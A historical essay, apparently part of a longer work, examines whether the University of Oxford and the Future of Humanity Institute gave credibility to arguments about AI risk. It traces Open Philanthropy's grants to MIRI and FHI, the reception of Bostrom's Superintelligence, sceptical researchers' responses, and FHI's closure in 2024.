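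According to the same notes, a researcher cost FHI at least about £55,000 a year, including an £8,000 infrastructure charge that went to Oxford. The notes describe such payments as being for services "and affiliation".

### Nick Beckstead's route from critic's correspondent to colleague

Beckstead, who wrote up that conversation, was an FHI research fellow at the time. He warned readers that he might have been lenient toward his employer. A question he sent in advance suggests that FHI had wanted to hire him a year earlier but lacked the money.

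Beckstead had known Karnofsky since well before working at Oxford. As a graduate student at Rutgers, according to the EA Forum, he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. His exchange with Karnofsky about small probabilities, in the comments on GiveWell's blog, dates from August 2010. After his comparison with voting failed, Beckstead said he couldn't tell how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he was confident that the odds were at least one in a thousand. He thought a donor could likewise set a minimum for the odds of an existential catastrophe without knowing the exact figure.

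Karnofsky replied that he couldn't comfortably put SI's chance of success above any threshold. He still rejected this kind of reasoning in January 2014, when he told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that it was "absurd" to infer a minimum probability from uncertainty. Beckstead's early arguments therefore don't explain why Karnofsky later took AI risk seriously.

Karnofsky's working relationship with Beckstead may explain more. Beckstead worked at GiveWell in the summer of 2012, shortly after Karnofsky published his review of SI, and then went to FHI. He later became a programme officer at Open Philanthropy (Wiblin, 2017, *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*). By 2016 he and Karnofsky were housemates. Karnofsky wrote that some of his exposure to other people's views had come through Beckstead, who had much stronger connections to effective altruists. He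 considered his changing social circle a relatively minor factor.

Beckstead had earned a place at GiveWell before he had one at Oxford, so Karnofsky's trust in him can't have depended on FHI's name. FHI may still have mattered as his employer, because it paid him to think about humanity's long-term future alongside others doing the same. He then brought what he learned to a funder who already knew him. A private institute with enough money could have had the same influence.

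In 2015 Open Philanthropy paid Daniel Dewey, the former SI associate at FHI, to survey the field of AI risk, and he then became its programme officer for the subject. When the funder assessed MIRI in 2016, it relied mainly on the opinions of Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey, the last two of whom had come from FHI. However, Karnofsky says he already considered the danger real by early 2015, so Dewey's survey can't have been what first convinced him.

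### Why this case cannot isolate Oxford's effect

Bostrom was already an Oxford professor when Karnofsky rejected SI's case in 2012, and Karnofsky knew his work. Bostrom's affiliation didn't change afterward, so it can't by itself explain why Karnofsky later took AI risk seriously.

The affiliation could still have mattered in combination with something new. The obvious candidate is *Superintelligence*, because Karnofsky noticed that its message was close to MIRI's but was received far better. Bostrom's Oxford position is one possible reason. But he also wrote more clearly than MIRI's staff, and his book came out just as deep learning was making powerful AI seem less remote. Separating these causes would require something like the same book by a MIRI author in the same year.

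Between 2012 and 2015 Karnofsky also moved to a city full of AI researchers, MIRI became better organised, and his respect for effective altruists grew. He says these changes reinforced one another. A single case with so many changes can show which explanations are consistent with the record, but not how much each one contributed.

### What Open Philanthropy asked of each institute

The grants are another kind of evidence, because the funder had to explain publicly why each institute deserved money. If it judged FHI more leniently, Oxford's name might be a reason.

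| Year | Recipient | Amount | Main basis that the funder gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year | MIRI's early work on the problem, and doubt about the funder's own low opinion of its research |
| 2017 | FHI | £1.62 million (about $2.0 million) | Beckstead's high opinion of Bostrom, his book and FHI's staff |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | Strong praise from one leading machine learning researcher |
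| 2018 | FHI | Up to £13.4 million over three years | A brief list of what the money would pay for |

MIRI (2016) announced the first of these as the largest grant it had ever received. To get it, MIRI went through an unusually thorough review. Open Philanthropy asked it to choose five recent results, all of them mathematical. Four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, shared the reading with eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors. Dewey alone spent about 100 hours on the review, and the group then met for a whole day.

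One of the papers concerned software that may install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Kurt Gödel's theorems make this difficult because they prevent a sufficiently powerful logical system from proving its own consistency. In the paper's scheme, a version that can approve *n* further generations approves a successor that can approve *n* − 1, so the designers can make the chain as long as they choose, but it must be finite.

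The outside reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews* (2016), guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The funder's own advisers cared less about its difficulty than about whether it would make AI safer. One called it the most impressive MIRI paper he or she knew, but rated it less promising than most safety research because advanced AI would probably not reason by proving theorems. The same adviser mentioned that people might build tools instead of agents, so Karnofsky's old objection persisted to some extent.

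The other papers did worse. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, quotes an outside reviewer who thought the researchers clever but said they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares replied that MIRI chose such problems partly because they were "an awkward fit for academia". That is reasonable for a charity that wants to do what universities neglect, but it makes academic approval harder to get. Open Philanthropy's advisers compared all five results to what a bright graduate student might manage alone in one to three years.

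The funder paid about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget anyway. It wasn't sure of its judgment, and it credited MIRI with writing about aligning AI's values since 2001, when few others did. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. On this view, SI's argument needed a better advocate, and Bostrom could have been that advocate at any university.

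In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave FHI a grant worth more than a year and a half of FHI's income. Open Philanthropy (2017) describes no comparable review of FHI's papers. Beckstead investigated the grant, and the case for it relies openly on his opinions. He considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis of AI risk so far, and he valued FHI's technical collaboration with Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy (2017) does not list the Oxford affiliation among FHI's strengths, and the funder worried that FHI's limited skill in machine learning and biotechnology might reduce its credibility on those subjects.

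The funder's other reservations were that FHI's junior researchers had little guidance and that much of its best work came from Bostrom, whose salary was already covered. Yet Open Philanthropy's next award, in 2018, was far larger. It offered up to about £4.5 million a year, while FHI had recently been spending about £1 million a year. Open Philanthropy's public explanation is a few paragraphs about research on AI, biosecurity and humanity's long-term prospects, and about a training programme. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) described the award as the largest donation in the history of the university's philosophy faculty.

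Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for more evidence than it asked of FHI, at least in public, and gave MIRI less money. There are good reasons for this that don't involve Oxford's prestige. Outside mathematicians and computer scientists can check a proof, but there is no similar test for a book about the strategic consequences of superintelligence. FHI had also produced the book that helped change Karnofsky's mind, and it worked on biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy supported for separate reasons. Beckstead had worked at FHI, which gave him better information about it than any credential could but may also have biased him. He was also the main investigator for MIRI's first grant, however, so the difference in treatment wasn't simply a result of different people evaluating the two institutes.

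The gap in scrutiny later narrowed, when a single committee set the size of grants to both MIRI and FHI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes the grant to MIRI, which was $2.65 million over two years. According to Open Philanthropy, FHI's grant was a further $939,263 for doctoral students.

A reviewer's academic standing affected MIRI's funding in 2017. In explaining the renewal, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had earlier worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It then received a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or disproved them. The machine learning community considered the reviewer outstanding. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that SI lacked impressive endorsements, and this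 one persuaded Open Philanthropy to raise its support from $500,000 a year to $1.25 million, even though most of its advisers remained sceptical.

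## Who got the credit after Bostrom's Superintelligence

By the end of 2014, the case for worrying about superintelligence had an Oxford author, an Oxford publisher and some famous readers. The argument became well known, but most of the credit went to Bostrom and his university, and little went to SI, which by then called itself MIRI.

### The audience for an Oxford book

*Superintelligence* had sold more than 250,000 copies by 2020 and appeared in 31 languages, according to *AI*, the University of Oxford's case to Britain's research assessors about the effects of FHI's work. Oxford also said the book had reached over seven million people online. That probably overstates the book's reach, because Bostrom's 2015 TED talk alone had about seven million views on two websites, and people who watched the talk didn't necessarily read the book.

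The book's best-known admirers were rich or eminent people outside AI research. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates recommended it too. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, reports both endorsements and adds that the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered the book important. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, his book's chapter on FHI, Ough (2025) points out that such praise has an awkward side, since executives like Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly.

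Academic reviewers were respectful. Thorn, a philosopher at Düsseldorf, called the book "systematic and scholarly" and thought its subject very important if Bostrom's arguments were correct. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Taking superintelligence seriously* for *Futures*, the journal that had printed the debate over Bostrom's article in 2003. He considered the book "a seminal contribution" to several fields and complained that people often misdescribed Bostrom's ideas. He was then at Arizona State University but joined FHI a year later, so he was probably a sympathetic reader.

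Journalists told their readers about Bostrom's Oxford affiliation. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) traces that winter's media interest to remarks by Musk and Stephen Hawking and to a book by "Oxford professor Nick Bostrom". Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, introduces him as a philosopher who directs an institute at the University of Oxford. These descriptions show that the affiliation was visible, as the claim about legitimacy requires, but not that it persuaded anyone.

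Stuart Armstrong, who also worked at FHI, wrote a short popular book on the same danger, *Smarter Than Us*, which MIRI published in 2014. It attracted far less attention than *Superintelligence*, so an author's Oxford job was evidently not enough to make a book on this subject famous. But the comparison is rough, because Armstrong was less well known than Bostrom, his book was far less substantial, and MIRI could not promote a book as a large university press could. It therefore doesn't show how much of the success of *Superintelligence* came from its publisher's name and how much from its contents.

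### How Bostrom came to stand for the argument

In his 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian never names Yudkowsky. He mentions SI in one sentence, saying that its "primary founder", a former Extropian, published a stream of writing on the dangers of AI. The profile is otherwise detailed enough to include Bostrom's smoothies and the 14 lamps in his office. Readers would not have learned from it that Yudkowsky had spent the previous decade making the case for Friendly AI.

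Khatchadourian, however, did not credit Bostrom with inventing the whole argument. He wrote that the book was not meant to be deeply original and that Bostrom's contribution was to "impose the rigors of analytic philosophy on a messy corpus of ideas". He also thought that without Bostrom these ideas might never have survived outside "the half-crazy Internet ecosystem where they formed". This comes close to saying that Oxford made SI's ideas respectable, but Khatchadourian credited Bostrom's way of thinking rather than Oxford.

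The comparison between a village idiot and Einstein shows how Yudkowsky's share of the credit could disappear. Bostrom credits him with it in *Superintelligence*. In the profile, Bostrom explains the same idea in conversation, and Khatchadourian presents it as Bostrom's. Bostrom may well have mentioned Yudkowsky in the interview, but the book's acknowledgement did not reach the magazine's much larger audience.

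Bostrom had earned some of the credit. Chen names him as the creator of the paperclip thought experiment, which he published in 2003. The Future of Life Institute's *From the New Yorker*, a notice about the profile, credits him with introducing the concept of existential risk, which he did in a 2002 paper.

AI researchers who defended Bostrom tended to credit the argument to more distinguished figures. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell wrote in 2016 that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had all pointed to risks from AI, and that Wiener had stated the central problem clearly in 1960. They did not mention Yudkowsky, though Russell had discussed his work in a textbook. They were answering a sceptical AI researcher, who would give more weight to Turing's name.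 Their list is also historically fair, since Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. If the argument belongs to Wiener and Good, neither SI nor Oxford can take credit for originating it.

### Oxford's case to the research assessors

Every few years Britain assesses its universities' research and uses the results to help decide how much public money each one gets. For the 2021 assessment, universities submitted short case studies of how their research had affected the world outside academia. Oxford's philosophers submitted one on FHI's work on AI.

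In a five-page document, the University of Oxford described "a distinct lack of rigorous mainstream and academic exploration" of the subject before *Superintelligence*. It credited the book with consolidating the arguments about risk and developing many of the concepts that AI alignment work now rests on, such as the orthogonality thesis. "Consolidating" implies that there were earlier arguments, but Oxford didn't say whose they were, and the document doesn't mention SI, MIRI or Yudkowsky.

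This omission is weaker evidence that Oxford wanted to hide SI than it may seem. The form was for research that Oxford's own staff had done between 2013 and 2020, and much of SI's work on the argument was older than that. Oxford also had nothing to gain by sharing the credit and only about 500 words to describe the research. Still, the resulting official history of the subject does not mention SI.

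Oxford's statement about the lack of earlier work is loosely true. Few academics had written on the subject, as Chalmers complained in 2010. But by 2014 the literature included his long article, 26 commentaries on it and a Springer volume with three chapters by SI's staff. An outsider who relied on Oxford's description would underestimate how much discussion had already taken place, some of it in academic journals.

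The evidence of influence is mixed. Oxford quotes members of the public who said online that the book had changed their minds, but these quotations don't show how many people it persuaded. Oxford also lists recommendations by parliamentary committees that had heard from FHI's staff. For example, after Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence in 2016, a House of Commons committee called for a standing commission on AI. After Bostrom gave evidence in 2017, a House of Lords committee called for more doctoral places in AI and for researchers to consider how others might misuse their work. Legislators had certainly heard from FHI, but their proposals are very different from SI's argument about superintelligence.

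The case study also includes a testimonial from a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, who wrote that Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste" had been important in the organisation's early thinking about the long-run future. Bostrom's essay of that name had put Karnofsky off. Both reactions may be genuine, because the organisation had staff besides Karnofsky, but Oxford chose to include the more flattering one.

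FHI's own history credits outsiders more than the university's does. Sandberg concedes that FHI was often not the only early actor, and that for many topics its outside associates did "the lion's share of field building". He also includes a photograph of FHI and MIRI staff discussing future plans over breakfast in December 2012.

### Sceptics among AI researchers

Oxford's name gave Bostrom much less credibility among the people who built AI. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that those who thought AI posed no problem tended to work in the field. Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor, told him it was "ridiculous" to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Another leading researcher compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, who worked at Microsoft, objected that the debate was really about religion, though people thought it was about technology.

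In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by asking fellows of the main American AI association when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports the answers of the 80 who replied, 41 per cent of those he asked.

| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
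| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as too distant to foresee and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied that he hadn't asked the experts about threats. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" but was very worried. They also pointed to a survey Bostrom had used, which polled the 100 most cited AI researchers. By their account, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity.

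Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument in this exchange. Bostrom had written in the book that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough, so a survey about timing could not refute it. An objection about timing can still be a good reason to work on something else first. Etzioni had told Khatchadourian that the field would one day have to face the philosophical questions. AI has since advanced much faster than most of the sceptics expected.

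The episode also shows that the Oxford affiliation gave Bostrom little protection from criticism. The researchers who rejected the argument did so knowing where he worked. Etzioni had quoted an anonymous fellow of the association who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and Etzioni later apologised to Bostrom for using the quote.

According to Sandberg, AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI's researchers began to publish regularly at AI conferences to earn standing in the field. In 2016, for instance, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind presented a paper on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, a problem Armstrong had also worked on with MIRI's researchers. If Oxford's name had been enough to convince these practitioners, FHI would have had less need to publish at their conferences.

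### Other reasons why opinion changed

At least four other things happened at about the same time as the book, and most of them had some connection with Oxford.

| Possible cause | When | How it could have changed minds | Connection with FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | From about 2010 | Made powerful AI look less remote | None |
| Stuart Russell's support | Prominent from 2014 | Showed that a leading AI researcher shared the worry | He gave the main address at FHI's 2013 conference |
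| Puerto Rico conference | January 2015 | Brought AI researchers and safety advocates together | Bostrom spoke there |
| Elon Musk's money | 2015 | Gave academics a reason to work on safety | Musk had praised Bostrom's book, and FHI shared the largest grant |

Deep learning is the strongest rival explanation because neither institute contributed to it. This method, which trains large networks of simple units to find patterns in data, suddenly began to work well when cheap processors and huge datasets became available. Khatchadourian gives several examples of how it surprised people. On a common test of labelling photographs, Google's system had reached an error rate of 4.8 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for people. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe an image would need another round of basic research, which he expected to take at least 20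 years. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". By then DeepMind's program had taught itself to play seven Atari games, three of them better than any human.

Bart Selman, who co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, recalled to Khatchadourian that its members had found the danger interesting but "all academic", because they believed it was not going to happen. The results of the next few years undermined that reason for ignoring it. But faster progress alone doesn't show that a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal. People who became impressed by AI after 2012 had to get that argument from somewhere else, and *Superintelligence* was the fullest version on sale. Deep learning probably explains better than Bostrom's book when attitudes changed, but the book helps explain which worry people took up.

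Russell gave the argument the support of an expert in the relevant field, which Oxford could not. He told AI researchers how Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, and how Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Russell used the story to show that an expert's confidence that a technology is far off can be very weak evidence. FHI helped interest him in the argument, as its manager claimed in 2014, but so did Yudkowsky, whose work Russell already knew.

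Other AI researchers had spoken up before him. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a widely read Slate Star Codex blog post, lists eminent researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers, and argues that such researchers had helped to raise the issue from the start. The list shows that the subject would have had some respectable advocates without Bostrom, but it can't show what most researchers thought, because the people on it were chosen for their agreement.

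The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by MIT physicist Max Tegmark, organized the Puerto Rico conference. Someone advised Tegmark to put Valium in the guests' drinks to prevent fights. Tegmark said that by the time Bostrom spoke, people were ready to listen to one another. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial", a phrase mild enough to endorse without accepting any of SI's six steps.

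The conference and the new institutes linked other universities to the cause. Khatchadourian writes that they added a "gloss of respectability" to Bostrom's ideas, because the people speaking up were no longer just former Extropians. He mentions Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded a centre for existential risk at Cambridge. These endorsements were not fully independent of FHI or SI. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the Cambridge centre's first executive director, and Tegmark had written a paper with Bostrom in 2005. Jaan Tallinn, the SI donor who had argued with Karnofsky in 2011, helped to found both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. SI had persuaded Tallinn without Oxford's help, and both institutions had better academic connections than SI.

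Musk then pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, and nearly 300 applicants sought a share of the first round. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) announced that FHI and the Cambridge centre would jointly receive £1 million, the largest grant in the programme, from money given by Musk and Open Philanthropy. Oxford linked FHI's growth to the success of *Superintelligence*, which Musk had endorsed. His money was therefore partly a result of the book's reception, but it also gave academics who would never have read Bostrom a reason to write a proposal on AI safety. According to Khatchadourian, FHI was also helping to evaluate the programme's proposals, which is one sign of how few people then worked on the subject.

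*Superintelligence* might have done nearly as well if Bostrom had written it at another good university, with the same progress in deep learning and the same readers. Nothing in its reception isolates the effect of Oxford in particular.

### What the association cost FHI

An obscure institution can gain credit from its ties to a respectable one, but Bostrom was aware that such ties could also embarrass the respectable one. He told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that academics stayed away because they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". He had spent much of his career close to people many academics would have put in that category.

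FHI seems to have had low standing among Oxford's philosophers. A don from another department told Ough that they "didn't have much regard for it". Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said this was because the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". None of the people Ough quotes blames SI, MIRI or LessWrong for the faculty's opinion. Some of the philosophers may have disliked FHI's ties to these groups, but there is no record of it, and FHI's own habits are enough to explain the poor relations.

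Other associations damaged FHI's reputation more visibly. Musk's support became an embarrassment as his own reputation changed, and *The Guardian* called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" in its headline about FHI's closure. FHI had also moved into a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2021. When Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed in late 2022, his fraud harmed the reputation of the whole effective altruism movement, including FHI.

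The most serious embarrassment came from the Extropians' mailing list, to which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both once belonged. In 1996 Bostrom had sent the list an email in which he asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Émile Torres found it, and in January 2023 Bostrom published it himself with an apology in which he called it "disgusting". Torres and other critics took both documents as evidence that longtermism had eugenic motives, and some of FHI's own staff thought the apology insensitive. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. SI had no part in this, but several of the ideas had first circulated on the list, so FHI's origins did eventually harm it.

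### The closure in 2024

FHI's staff blamed the Faculty of Philosophy for the institute's end. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says FHI's administrators had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after the funder and the university had approved it. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Because of the hiring freeze, it never spent much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

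Oxford has said very little about the closure. In a statement quoted by Asterisk, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI as a result, while recognising the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom, who says that the university privately told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

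Several critics who had worked at FHI partly blamed its management. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of FHI's research was of low quality and that Bostrom's autocratic leadership had stopped him from noticing what was going wrong. Sandberg concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" to keep a stable relationship with the faculty.

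The order of events favours an administrative explanation for the conflict. The faculty imposed its freeze in 2020, about two years before Bankman-Fried's collapse and more than two before Bostrom's email became public. Those scandals can't have started the conflict, though they may have left FHI with fewer defenders. The Global Priorities Institute, which belonged to the same faculty and also studied the long-run future, outlived FHI. Ough considers it less eccentric than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. This suggests that the faculty could tolerate the subject and objected largely to how FHI worked.

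The closure is therefore little evidence of whether Oxford rejected the arguments about AI, but it does weaken the idea that the university endorsed them. The neighbouring philosophers thought little of FHI, so its Oxford address was not a sign of the university's collective approval.

### A hearing without Oxford

In September 2025, 17 months after FHI closed, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt. Neither held a university post. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was among those who praised it. It also received hostile reviews, including one by Adam Becker in *The Atlantic*. *Superintelligence* had met with roughly the same mixture of fame,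 eminent praise and expert scorn in 2014.

The general public is worried too. Repeated polls have found that Americans are more concerned than excited about AI.

So MIRI's leaders can now win a large audience under their own names, and fear of AI has outlasted FHI. But this doesn't show that they could have done the same in 2012, when AI was mostly a matter for specialists. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot and could judge for themselves how capable it was. Readers in 2012 had to imagine nearly everything SI was warning about, so they had more need of someone else's opinion on whether the warnings deserved their attention.

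The earlier help may also have contributed to the later success. If *Superintelligence* made the subject respectable, it was still respectable when Oxford closed Bostrom's institute ten years later. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for editors, reviewers and readers who had been hearing about the danger from professors for a decade. The polls are also limited because they measure how many people are afraid, not where the fear came from. Most people who worry about AI have probably never heard of either institute.
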